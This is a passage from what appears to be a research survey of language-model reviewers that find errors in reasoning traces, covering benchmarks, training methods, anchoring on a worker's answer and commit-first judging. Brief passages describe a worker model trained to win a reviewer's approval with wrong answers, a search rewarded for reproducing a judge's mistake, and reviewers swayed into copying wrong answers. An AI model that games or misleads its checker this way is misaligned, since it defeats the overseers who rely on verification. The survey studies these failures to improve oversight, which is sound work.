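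The third row is Jia and colleagues' own method, which needs no continuations. The scorer gives each prefix an error probability pₜ. Training pushes a weighted average of these probabilities towards 1 if the trace's final answer was wrong and towards 0 if it was right. Each weight is proportional to exp(pₜ/α), so prefixes with higher error probabilities count for more. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and α = 1 as in the main experiments, the weighted average is 0.65, compared with 0.5 for a plain average.

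Using only the highest probability would fit the idea of a weakest link more exactly, but it failed in practice. The complete trace is itself a prefix and contains everything needed to judge the answer, so the scorer learned to evaluate only that prefix and gave all the earlier ones a meaningless value. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted version also has a weakness, because it treats every prefix of a trace that reaches the right answer as sound, including the double-counted course choices.

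### Reviewers trained by reinforcement learning

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *RefCritic* that training a model to copy good critiques mostly improved its verdicts on whether solutions were right. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques from a larger model, after removing those with a wrong verdict. On solutions to AIME 2025 problems, the share of right verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. Yet when the worker revised its solutions using the critiques, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Many critiques reached the right verdict through shallow or faulty reasoning, and many were too vague to act on.

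Tang and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning with two rewards. The reviewer gets 1 point if it correctly judges whether the solution's final answer is right. If the solution is wrong and the reviewer has said so, the worker writes eight revisions, and the reviewer also gets the fraction of them that reach the right answer. Three correct revisions would bring its total to 1.375. To save computing time, the researchers used only the judgment reward for the first 600 training steps and both rewards for the next 300.

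Accuracy after revision rose to 21.2%. When Tang and colleagues used only the verdict reward for the last 300 steps, it rose only to 19.6%, so most of the gain came from rewarding verdicts, and rewarding successful revisions added 1.6 points. The critiques also grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, long enough to go through a solution step by step. This may explain why the reviewer became better at locating errors, although neither reward directly measures this. Its ProcessBench average rose from 49.7 to 68.0. A version based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 68.8 to 77.1.

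Like other answer-based methods, the verdict reward gives a reviewer no credit for objecting to a flawed trace when its final answer is right.

*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rewarded verdicts on parts of a trace instead. The worker first learned to divide its traces into chunks that each serve one purpose, because splitting at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it. Xiong and colleagues then sampled 16 continuations from the end of each chunk. The usual rule counts a chunk as good if any continuation reaches the right answer. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed from the start of a chunk and only 4 from its end, the chunk still passes, even though it has clearly done harm. One of the paper's alternatives divides the success rate after the chunk by the rate before it, which gives 0.33 here, and rejects the chunk if the ratio is at or below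 a threshold such as 0.8.

The reviewer writes an analysis of the chunk, gives a verdict, and earns 1 point if the verdict matches the label. The best 7-billion-parameter version averaged 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for an ordinary scorer trained on the same labels and 53.8 for the reviewer trained under the usual rule. Better use of noisy continuation labels can therefore make up for much of their weakness.

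The reviewer scored 60.5 with the ratio labels. The score fell to 47.9 when the reviewer gave its verdict without an analysis. It fell by the same amount when 56.5% of the training examples were good chunks instead of exactly half, because the reviewer came to pass nearly everything. A small imbalance therefore had a large effect, which matters because most steps in ordinary traces are sound. Labelling took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors.

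A scorer can even be trained without step labels or known answers. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) put a plus or minus sign after each step of a trace and measured the probability a language model gave each sign. Suppose the probabilities of a plus after the four steps of the sales trace are 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. The score for step 3 being the first error is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.49, and the score for there being no error is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16. Training rewards the scorer for choosing positions to which the language model gives high probability. The language model is given several marked traces in one sequence, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones.

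The starting model was Qwen2.5-14B. Choosing the most probable position directly, one trace at a time, gave it these scores in the first row:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable position, no training | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Unsupervised training | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The second row averages 48.4, a clear improvement. But the same Qwen model averaged 49.7 in Tang and colleagues' tests when they simply prompted it to write a critique. The unsupervised method seems to make a quick scorer perform about as well as the model's own written critiques, with less compute per trace.

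ProcessBench scores don't predict how well a reviewer will do at every task. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten scorers each pick the best of eight solutions to a problem, and all ten averaged between 60.0% and 60.8% accuracy. Math-Shepherd's scorer and the one trained on human labels tied at 60.4%, although their ProcessBench scores are 31.5 and 56.5. Picking a solution only requires a rough ranking, whereas a reviewer that cuts and corrects a trace has to find the first wrong step.

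### A reviewer that flags the right number of steps

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, trained a single 1.5-billion-parameter model to both write reasoning and review it. The model writes a step, critiques it, and marks it 1 for right or 0 for wrong before writing the next. An early version was trained on 5,056 reasoning traces with critiques by GPT-5. It flagged 11% of its steps as wrong, although about 20% were. It passed 94.3% of the correct steps but flagged only 31.1% of the wrong ones.

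Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for getting the final answer right, for correctly judging whether that answer was right, and for following the format. No reward depended directly on its verdicts on earlier steps, but those verdicts still improved. The final version flagged 57.3% of the wrong steps and accepted 85.1% of the correct ones, and the harmonic mean of the two rates rose from 45.9 to 67.4. This mean can't be compared with a ProcessBench score, because it counts every step separately and doesn't test whether the model finds the first error.

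The final version flagged 23% of steps when 19% were wrong. By the study's own counts, about half of the flagged steps were sound. Xu and colleagues cite the similarity of the two percentages as a sign that the critiques are reliable, but the percentages can be similar even when many flags are on sound steps.

The true share of false alarms may be higher still, because the labels came from another model, GPT-5-mini. Xu and colleagues checked these labels by having Claude Opus 4.7 label the AIME 2024 traces as well. GPT-5-mini labeled 19.2% of those steps wrong, and Claude only 10.1%. If GPT-5-mini's labels are correct, 52% of the model's flags on these traces were false alarms; the share works out to about 73% if Claude's are.

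Such a reviewer would cut long traces far too early. Xu and colleagues split the traces at every blank line, which produced around 250 steps each. If the reviewer passes a sound step 85% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 20% chance of passing ten sound steps in a row. To pass 250 sound steps in a row nine times out of ten, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.04% per step. Larger steps would allow a higher rate because there would be fewer of them, which is another reason to divide traces into chunks.

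### Harder tests

ProcessBench has become less demanding as models have improved, and its traces come from fairly weak models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 recent Olympiad-level problems, most of which call for a proof. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, and judged 42% of the steps wrong. They rejected any step that relied on an earlier mistake and any claim without enough justification.

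Pandit and colleagues tested 29 reviewers in October 2025. They used two prompts: one told the reviewer to name the first wrong step, and the other told it to label every step, so that the first "wrong" label gave the position. These are the scores of nine reviewers, calculated as in ProcessBench:

| Reviewer | Names the first wrong step | Labels every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
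| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| o3 | 57.3 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.8 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4 | 52.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 7.3 |

Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the table only shows how reviewers compared in late 2025. DeepSeek-R1 is in the lower half of the table, but as the reviewer in T3LLM it had a reference answer and easier questions.

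Some models that scored well on ProcessBench did much worse on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 58.0 on ProcessBench, but its published averages on Hard2Verify imply that it passed about 98% of the sound solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a scorer trained specifically for mathematics, fell from 78.3 to 37.3. Among the general models, weaker reviewers passed more of the wrong steps rather than guessing at random. Models that were better at reviewing also tended to be better at mathematics.

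The choice of prompt changed some models' scores by more than 10 points. Labelling every step helped most of the strong models, perhaps because it makes them look at each step, but it lowered the score of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, from 45.2 to 33.6. Longer reasoning also helped, raising gpt-oss-120B's score at labelling steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Majority votes over up to 16 quick reviews by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely improved its score, and Xiong and colleagues gained only about 2 points from a vote of eight. A vote cannot recover a subtle error if several quick reviews all miss it.

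How easily a reviewer catches errors also depends on the worker, the model that wrote the solution. The three workers also served as reviewers, and all three caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. Claude was the weakest worker, with 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. A stronger worker makes fewer mistakes, but a reviewer is more likely to miss the ones it does make.

Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps each model got right when solving problems with the share it judged correctly when reviewing its own solutions. The second was nearly always higher, which they take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because a reviewer that passed every step would be right exactly as often as the solver was, so even a little skill at reviewing puts it ahead.

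Other step-level tests plant errors in correct solutions. PRMBench (2025) uses solutions from OpenAI's human-labelled set, and Socratic-PRMBench (2025) has a model insert specified types of mistakes. Planting errors makes it easy to test one type at a time, but Tsui's results suggest that planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

### Which errors get through

Neither ProcessBench nor Hard2Verify gives miss rates by type of error. Zheng and colleagues decided not to have their experts classify the errors because they found it impractical. The available evidence is a set of examples and some figures on difficulty and position.

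Reviewers' clearest weakness is missing unsupported claims. Pandit and colleagues read reviews by Seed-OSS-36B and repeatedly found it accepting claims that the solution had only partly justified. In one Olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an equality to hold for every input but proved it for only one. The reviewer accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Reviewers miss omitted cases in a similar way. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a number α as a whole number m plus a remainder, and dealt only with odd m. Human labellers pointed out that it had left out a case with even m. Seed-OSS-36B passed this step too. The step contains no false equation to test, unlike the cosine identity that QwQ refuted by trying 30°. To notice the gap, the reviewer has to work out for itself which cases exist. The same is true of the double-counted course choices.

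Reviewers also miss simple slips, at least when they are small models. The final Stepwise Think-Critique model approved the statement that 3 megaparsecs equal 3,000 parsecs, which is wrong by a factor of 1,000. It did catch a misread condition in one problem and a false claim of uniqueness in another. These examples don't show whether it misses slips more or less often than gaps in an argument.

Most first errors in ProcessBench come early, within the first four steps for GSM8K and MATH and a little later for the Olympiad sets. In the longer Hard2Verify solutions, they tend to appear in the middle. Neither study reports how reviewer accuracy varies with the position of the error. Late errors are probably harder to locate, because the reviewer has to check more correct steps before reaching them, and one false alarm along the way puts the cut in the wrong place.

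Reviewers face a different problem when the worker repairs its own error, because they can correctly reject the step but misjudge the trace as a whole. In one Stepwise Think-Critique example, the model computes the chance that a lottery player won the grand prize, given that the player won some prize. After finding the right method, it suggests 1 divided by the number of ways to choose 2 things from 6, and adds "Wait, no". The critique correctly rejects the suggestion. The trace then returns to the first method and reaches the right answer, 1/115. A T3LLM reviewer that cut the trace at the rejected suggestion would discard a recovery that the student could have learned from.

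Some reviewers raise false alarms more often as problems get harder. In ProcessBench, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 9% of the sound GSM8K traces but 42% of those from OlympiadBench. QwQ's rate rose from 5% to 45%, while o1-mini's stayed below 9% on every set.

None of these tests separates unusual solutions from routine ones. The closest evidence is a comparison in Hard2Verify, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a reviewer, wrongly rejected 7% of the sound steps in its own solutions and 15% of those in GPT-5's. It may judge another model's way of arguing too harshly, or its own too leniently. Either way, when a developer pairs two different models, some of the "corrections" are likely to replace sound reasoning.

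### Finding errors and fixing them

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues reported in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* that language models often failed to locate a mistake in a reasoning trace but could frequently correct it once they were told where it was. This result is a large part of the case for a separate reviewer. If finding errors is the bottleneck, a model that does only that, and does it well, should help an ordinary worker model a great deal.

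Models have since become considerably better at finding the first wrong step. By the end of 2024, o1-mini located the first error in 89% of the flawed GSM8K traces and 75% of those from Omni-MATH. A year later, GPT-5 scored 75.7 when checking Olympiad proofs written by frontier models. Part of the improvement comes from longer reasoning before the verdict, and part from training that rewards correct verdicts.

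But better judgement does not automatically lead to better revisions. The fine-tuned reviewer in the RefCritic experiments judged four out of five solutions correctly but barely helped the worker. The two results are compatible. Tyen and colleagues told their models exactly where the error was, while Tang and colleagues passed on a critique that could be vague. Their Qwen worker also solved only 14.4% of the AIME 2025 problems in one attempt, so many of the problems were probably too hard for it, however good the advice. Even with the best version of the reviewer, it solved only 21.2%.

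## How the worker's answer sways the reviewer

Reviewers also fail on problems they can solve. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) gives the simple example of counting the natural numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. Only the squares of primes do. The largest of these below 1,000 is 31² = 961, since the next prime is 37 and 37² = 1,369. The answer is therefore the number of primes up to 31, which is 11.

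Llama-3.1-8B counted the primes "less than 31", stopped at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, working alone, included 31 and answered 11. Qwen3-8B then reviewed Llama's solution and was warned that the solution might be wrong. Qwen3-8B changed the bound to "less than or equal to 31", but still copied Llama's list, which stops at 29, and answered 10.

Anchoring is a reviewer's tendency to follow the worker's answer after reading it. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify can't detect it, because they don't compare a reviewer's verdict with the answer it would have given without seeing the worker's.

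### Two ways to measure the gain

Zhang and Shrestha tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on questions in mathematics (2,500), general knowledge (2,500), programming (832) and reasoning (901). A program graded every answer. In each domain, they chose 12 pairs of models and had each member of a pair review the other, for a total of 48 pairs and 96 review directions. They gave the reviewer the question and the worker's full answer, and instructed it to keep a correct solution or repair a faulty one, and to write out a complete solution in either case.

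Let w be the worker's accuracy when working alone, s the accuracy of the stronger of the two models when working alone, and f the accuracy of the final answers after review. The gain over the worker is f − w, and the gain over the stronger model is f − s. Most studies of review report only f − w.

Review can improve on the worker's answers and still do worse than the reviewer would alone. On the mathematics questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.9% alone and Qwen3-8B scored 80.6%. When Qwen reviewed Llama's answers, about 74% of the final answers were correct, which is 33.2 points better than Llama alone but 6.4 points worse than Qwen alone. Zhang and Shrestha call this kind of gain capability transfer, because the stronger model is only supplying answers it could have given by itself. They call it verification only when the result beats both models.

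By that standard, review rarely works. It beat the stronger model in 9 of the 96 directions:

| | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the worker | +7.6 points | −1.6 points |
| Average gain over the stronger model | −3.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Directions that beat the stronger model | 1 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Directions that end below the worker alone | 1 of 48 | 22 of 48 |

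The counts include only differences whose 95% interval excludes zero. The two averages in the last column are equal because the worker is the stronger model in that case. Review also does worse relative to the stronger model as the gap between the two models widens. In the worst case for a weak reviewer, Llama-3.2-3B lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's programs by 12 points.

### Which model was right alone

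To find out where the gains and losses come from, Zhang and Shrestha sorted the questions by which model had answered correctly alone. The table gives the share of all questions in each group, averaged over the four domains:

| Right when working alone | Final answer | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | right | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Both | wrong | 1.9% | 1.9% |
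| Only the worker | right | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Only the worker | wrong | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Only the reviewer | right | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Only the reviewer | wrong | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| Neither | right | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Neither | wrong | 29.1% | 30.6% |

The gain over the worker equals the reviewer's right answers that are kept, minus the worker's right answers that are lost in review, plus the net change on questions that both models got right or both got wrong. For a stronger reviewer, the gain is 8.4 − 1.8 + (2.9 − 1.9) = 7.6 points, nearly all of it from capability transfer. For a weaker reviewer, it is 1.4 − 2.5 + (1.4 − 1.9) = −1.6 points.

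The same table shows why a stronger reviewer ends up below its own level. Compared with working alone, the reviewer gains 5.8 percentage points from questions that only the worker had right and 2.9 from questions that neither did. It loses 9.8 points from questions that only it had right and 1.9 from questions that both did. The net change is −3.0 points, which matches the published −3.1 apart from rounding. The largest item is the 9.8% of questions that the reviewer got right alone but wrong after reading the worker's wrong answer.

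When the reviewer had answered a question correctly on its own and the worker had not, a stronger reviewer still gave the right answer 40% of the time after reading the worker's answer, and a weaker reviewer did so 17% of the time. These are averages over the review directions. Pooling the questions raises the figure for stronger reviewers to about 46%, because pairs with a wide gap in strength contribute more of these questions and their stronger reviewers keep the right answer more often (60%, compared with 33% in closer pairs). In most cases where a reviewer lost the right answer, it gave the worker's wrong answer instead (53% for stronger reviewers and 65% for weaker ones).

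Reviewers abandoned correct answers more often when their own solutions were long or their token scores suggested low confidence. The length and confidence of the worker's answer had almost no relationship with how often this happened. These are only correlations, but they suggest that anchoring depends more on the reviewer's confidence in its own answer than on how confident the worker's answer appears.

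### Reviewing one's own answer

Perhaps any review can lead a model to abandon a correct answer, whoever wrote it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* gave early evidence for this, finding that models became less accurate when they revised their answers unaided. On 200 grade-school problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-criticism and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell much further on a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. The wrong options in that test often look plausible, and asking a model to find problems in an answer can push it towards one of them.

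Newer models don't show this decline. As a control, Zhang and Shrestha used the same prompt but gave reviewers their own earlier answers instead of the worker's. Qwen3-8B solved 783 of 1,000 mathematics problems alone, 788 after reviewing itself, and 743 after reviewing Ministral-8B. Of the 254 problems that Qwen had solved alone and Ministral had missed, Qwen still got 253 right after seeing its own solutions, but only 157 after seeing Ministral's. The drop in accuracy therefore comes from reading another model's answer rather than from the second pass itself.

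Self-review did little good either, with only five more problems solved per 1,000. The model mostly keeps the answer it is reviewing, so it preserves its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

### Right answers and wrong answers

A wrong answer can sway a model more than a right one, which suggests that reviewers do not simply follow what they read. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested this with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw the answers of six invented peers, and answered again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were divided, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous right answers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

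The comparison is slightly uneven because a model that starts out wrong is usually facing a question that is hard for it, and the peers gave only an answer choice, without an argument that might have helped. The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers when the peers were all wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones when they were all right, so it did little more than copy the group. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% and corrected 5.0%. Since models differ this much, a developer can measure how readily each candidate follows others before choosing a reviewer.

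Prompting the models to think more did not help them resist wrong peers while still accepting valid corrections. When asked to reason step by step, they abandoned 36.5% of their right answers under pressure from unanimous wrong peers, down from 63.9%, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections. When asked to reflect before giving a final answer, they mostly returned to their first answer. Six peers exert more pressure than one worker, so these rates shouldn't be applied to a single reviewer checking a single trace.

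### Reviewers from another model family

In the experiments so far, the reviewer can replace the worker's answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), the reviewer can only accept or reject the answer, and the worker tries again after a rejection.

The measure of success, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the worker's accuracy. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time, and the reviewer accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 54/66 = 82% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 22 points. If the reviewer accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead, the share falls to 54/86 = 63% and the gain to 3 points. A reviewer that accepts everything has a gain of zero, however well it can solve the problems itself.

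Verifier gain describes what happens if the worker can try as often as necessary. To test whether it holds with fewer attempts, Lu and colleagues ran 144 combinations of worker and reviewer with at most ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains matched the measured ones well, and the match was closer at ten attempts than at three.

They then compared 37 models on nine test sets, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Models gained least from reviewing their own answers, somewhat more from reviewing those of other models in their family (such as a large Llama model checking a small one), and most from reviewing those of other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their family. Training for reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy at solving problems by 35.4 points on average,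 and made them better at reviewing other families' answers but worse at reviewing their own.

Two explanations fit these results. The first is that reasoning models already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek ones, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The errors left in their final answers are ones these checks missed, so another check by the same model will probably miss them too. The second explanation is that reviewers are biased towards familiar reasoning. Lu and colleagues found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted.

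Differences in strength may explain part of the advantage. The models a strong reviewer checks outside its family are weaker on average, and their mistakes are easier to catch. Verifier gain also measures improvement over the worker alone. If a reviewer that scores 90% on its own filters the answers of a worker that scores 50% and raises the score to 80%, the gain is 30 points, but the result is still worse than the reviewer's own answers. So the study gives a reason to prefer an unrelated reviewer to a related one of similar ability, but it doesn't show whether the pair does better than the stronger model alone.

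Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. A completed Sudoku grid is much faster to check than to produce, whereas checking a fact takes the same knowledge as supplying it.

### Reviews that break a working answer

Following the worker too closely is only one way for a review to go wrong. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review programs for 116 competition problems. Both models used a high reasoning setting. The reviewer couldn't run the code, and its prompt required a complete final program. These are the shares of programs that passed hidden tests:

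| Worker | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it fixed 26 failing ones and broke 5 working ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, it fixed 3 and broke 13, in one case by replacing a correct method for keeping a running median with one that failed. In the harmful reviews that Xiang and colleagues read, the reviewer tended to discard a sound design, while in the helpful ones it repaired one flaw and left the rest of the program alone.

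The pattern agrees with the 96 directions, even though these models are much stronger and were reasoning at length. Claude's review added 18 points to GPT-5.5's score, but the result was still two problems short of Claude alone. The exception is GPT-5.5's review of itself, which added 12.9 points. GPT-5.5 spent 38.5 seconds on a draft and Claude spent 86.2, so GPT-5.5 may have done less checking the first time. The sample is small, and at least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting that had kept the test program from reading the code.

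A reviewer's own accuracy doesn't reveal how often it will break things. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, compared two reviewers that had each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly alone. Both then read the same drafts from a third model, 786 of which were right:

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |
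| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |

Haiku corrected slightly more drafts but still finished 51 answers behind. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than both the drafts and its own solo attempt, although a margin of ten questions could be luck. A developer choosing between such reviewers needs to test them on questions with known answers and count both the wrong answers each one fixes and the right answers it spoils.

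### Committing to an answer first

One remedy for anchoring is to make the reviewer solve the problem before it considers the worker's answer. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using a Qwen3-4B reviewer and grade-school mathematics problems. The wrong answers came from a model trained to win a reviewer's approval. The reviewer accepted 71.9% of these answers when the prompt told it to recompute the answer as part of its check, and 1.2% when it first had to write a line beginning "My answer:", with the worker's answer still in view.

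A reviewer that solves the problem independently and accepts only a matching answer can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its rate of false acceptance therefore can't be higher than its own error rate on the same problems, which was about 7% here. If a reviewer accepts wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes when working alone, it must be influenced by the worker.

Zhang and Shrestha had much less success with the same idea. Across four review directions, the reviewers had the right answer in 421 cases where the workers did not. They kept it in 256 of these cases with the ordinary prompt and in 231 when told to commit to an answer first. Reviewers that first wrote down a right answer kept it in 143 of 144 cases. But the worker's solution was already in the prompt, and the answer a reviewer wrote down as its own was often the worker's. On many of the mathematics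 problems, the reviewer skipped writing down an answer first.

The two results probably differ because Zhou's reviewer could solve 93% of its problems, while the worker was right on only about a fifth. A reviewer that finds the problems harder has more reason to rely on the text it is given. It is safer to hide the worker's answer until the reviewer has finished, though this takes a separate call. Zhou also tested this version, and the reviewer accepted about 1% of the wrong answers.

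Even then, the reviewer has to choose when its answer and the worker's disagree. Zhang and Shrestha gave reviewers both answers without saying who wrote which. When only the reviewer's answer was right, reviewers kept it 77–79% of the time, up from 42% under ordinary review. But they kept the worker's answer only 53–60% of the time when it was the only right one, down from 86%, because they often went back to their own wrong answers. The extra call helped when the reviewer was the stronger model and hurt when it was the weaker one.

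Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same shift in programming. A search procedure wrote 96 programs per run and kept those that scored best on a set of visible tests and a review by Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that received a high score but failed hidden tests:

| Task | Ordinary review, two runs | Reviewer commits first, two runs |
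|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

Claude's committed solution to the first task was correct, so comparing programs with it exposed the bad ones. Its solution to the second task accepted malformed input, and the search was rewarded for reproducing that mistake.

Gozel suggests a quick check before the review, which involves having the reviewer try the task a few times and testing its solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once in three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times and, as an ordinary reviewer, let through only 4 bad programs in 96. Neither solved the duration task. Three attempts per task give only a rough guide, and Opus was somewhat lucky that the interval solution it committed to was correct.

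Hiding the worker's answer can't help if the reviewer makes the same mistake on its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a test on medical images in which a model answered questions again without seeing its first, wrong answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was compatible with the original error. Answering afresh corrected only 120 of 1,498 wrong answers (8%). A reviewer from another model family may be less likely to repeat the worker's mistakes, but anyone using one should measure this.

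### Choosing between two independent answers

If the second model's own answer is useful but reading the worker's answer makes it worse, the two models can work separately and a program can pick one of the results. Independent answers did better in an early comparison in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another solved 83.0% of grade-school problems using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate responses solved 88.2%.

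Zhang and Shrestha trained a small classifier for each pair of models to estimate which of two answers is more likely to be right. It uses token probabilities, the lengths of the answers and whether they agree, along with features such as the subject of a question or the structure of a program. It does not follow the reasoning. The table compares it with review, using the stronger model alone as the baseline. Cost is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens read and written:

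| Method | Accuracy against the stronger model alone | Cost against the stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews | −3.0 points | 2.8 times |
| Weaker model reviews | −1.6 points | 2.6 times |
| Classifier chooses | +1.2 points | 1.9 times |

The classifier was not significantly worse than review in any of the 48 pairs. How much money it saves depends on token prices, because reviewers read a lot of text. If writing a token costs four times as much as reading one, using the classifier is only 2–11% cheaper than reviewing. The classifier also needs training questions with known answers. A simpler rule that doesn't need them, which picks the answer with the higher average token probability, scored 3.7 points below the stronger model.

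The classifier gained only 1.2 points for nearly twice the cost. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have gained 7.6 points, so the classifier achieved about a sixth of the possible gain. A commercial judging model that read both answers gained 4.1 points.

The trade-off changes when the purpose is to prepare training text. A developer with an answer key can see which of two traces ends correctly and needs no classifier. In the pairs where the stronger model reviewed, at least one of the two models, working alone, solved 68% of the questions. Review produced right answers to a further 2.9%, where both original answers were wrong. These are hard problems, which self-training loops tend to run short of. But a developer could instead spend the money on another independent attempt, and Zhang and Shrestha did not test whether that would solve as many.

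### From whole answers to single steps

None of these studies tests the full process of cutting a trace at its first wrong step, continuing it and training a student. In the 96 directions, the reviewer rewrites the whole answer. A T3LLM reviewer marks one step and writes a comment, so it cannot copy a final answer. It could still accept a bad step because the worker's text makes the step look natural, as Qwen3-8B did with the list of primes. How often this happens in step review is unknown.

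If a reference answer is available, a program can also discard the trace when the reviewer accepts the worker's wrong answer. But when the worker reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, its answer matches the reference, which gives a reviewer inclined to agree one more reason to do so.

The reviewers in the 96 directions were also general models with no special training. Reviewers trained with reinforcement learning on their verdicts, such as those of Tang and colleagues, might keep their own answers more often, but nobody has tested them in the same comparison.

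Most of the runs also had extended thinking turned off. Zhang and Shrestha repeated two of the mathematics directions with extended thinking turned on for Qwen3-8B, which raised its score when working alone from 414 to 482 out of 500. When it reviewed the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 93% of the answers that it had right and Llama had wrong, up from 77%, and it rarely adopted Llama's mistakes. When it reviewed the stronger Qwen3-32B, it lost 21 of 64 such answers, switching to Qwen3-32B's wrong answer in 14 of them. Both reviews still ended about 3 points below Qwen3-8B alone. One reviewer and two workers are thin evidence, but the results suggest that longer thinking reduces a weak worker's influence on the reviewer more than a strong worker's.

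### When the reviewer is the weaker model

A developer can review its best model's output only with weaker or equal models. The results are somewhat encouraging for this case. Eight of the nine successes among the 96 directions came from a weaker reviewer, and in seven of those eight the gap was at most 7 points. But a small gap is not enough, since of the 26 weaker reviewers within 8 points of the worker, 7 improved on its results and 7 made them worse.

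A weak reviewer helps mainly by leaving the worker's correct answers alone. In these close pairs, when only the worker had solved a question, the final answer stayed right 92% of the time with the successful reviewers and 72% with the harmful ones. The two groups contributed their own right answers about equally often (23% and 25% of the time).

That is a reason to give the reviewer less power than these experiments did. A weaker reviewer shouldn't be asked for a complete new solution every time, because each rewrite can lose a right answer. Xiang and colleagues propose that the reviewer first decide whether to intervene and keep the worker's design when in doubt, though they have not tested this. A developer can also require a specific objection that a program or the worker can check, such as a number for which an equation fails. The original answer can then survive a wrong objection. The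 drawback is that the worker may ignore a valid one.

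## Writing the correction

Once a reviewer has found the first wrong step, it can comment on the step, replace it, or rewrite the whole solution. In the sales example, the worker divided a four-month total of 57 by five. A T3LLM comment points out the wrong divisor and leaves the worker to redo the division. A replacement step would be "Four months remain, so their mean is 57 / 4 = 14.25", which leaves the worker only the subtraction. A full rewrite could start from the total of all five months, 87, and reach 15.75 by a different method from the worker's.

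A comment reveals the least about the answer, but the worker may ignore or misread it. A reviewer that writes a replacement step does part of the reasoning itself, so if that step is wrong, the student learns the error. A rewrite contains the answer by design and gives the reviewer the most chances to make new mistakes. It can also discard sound parts of the original, as happened in the harmful program reviews that Xiang and colleagues read.

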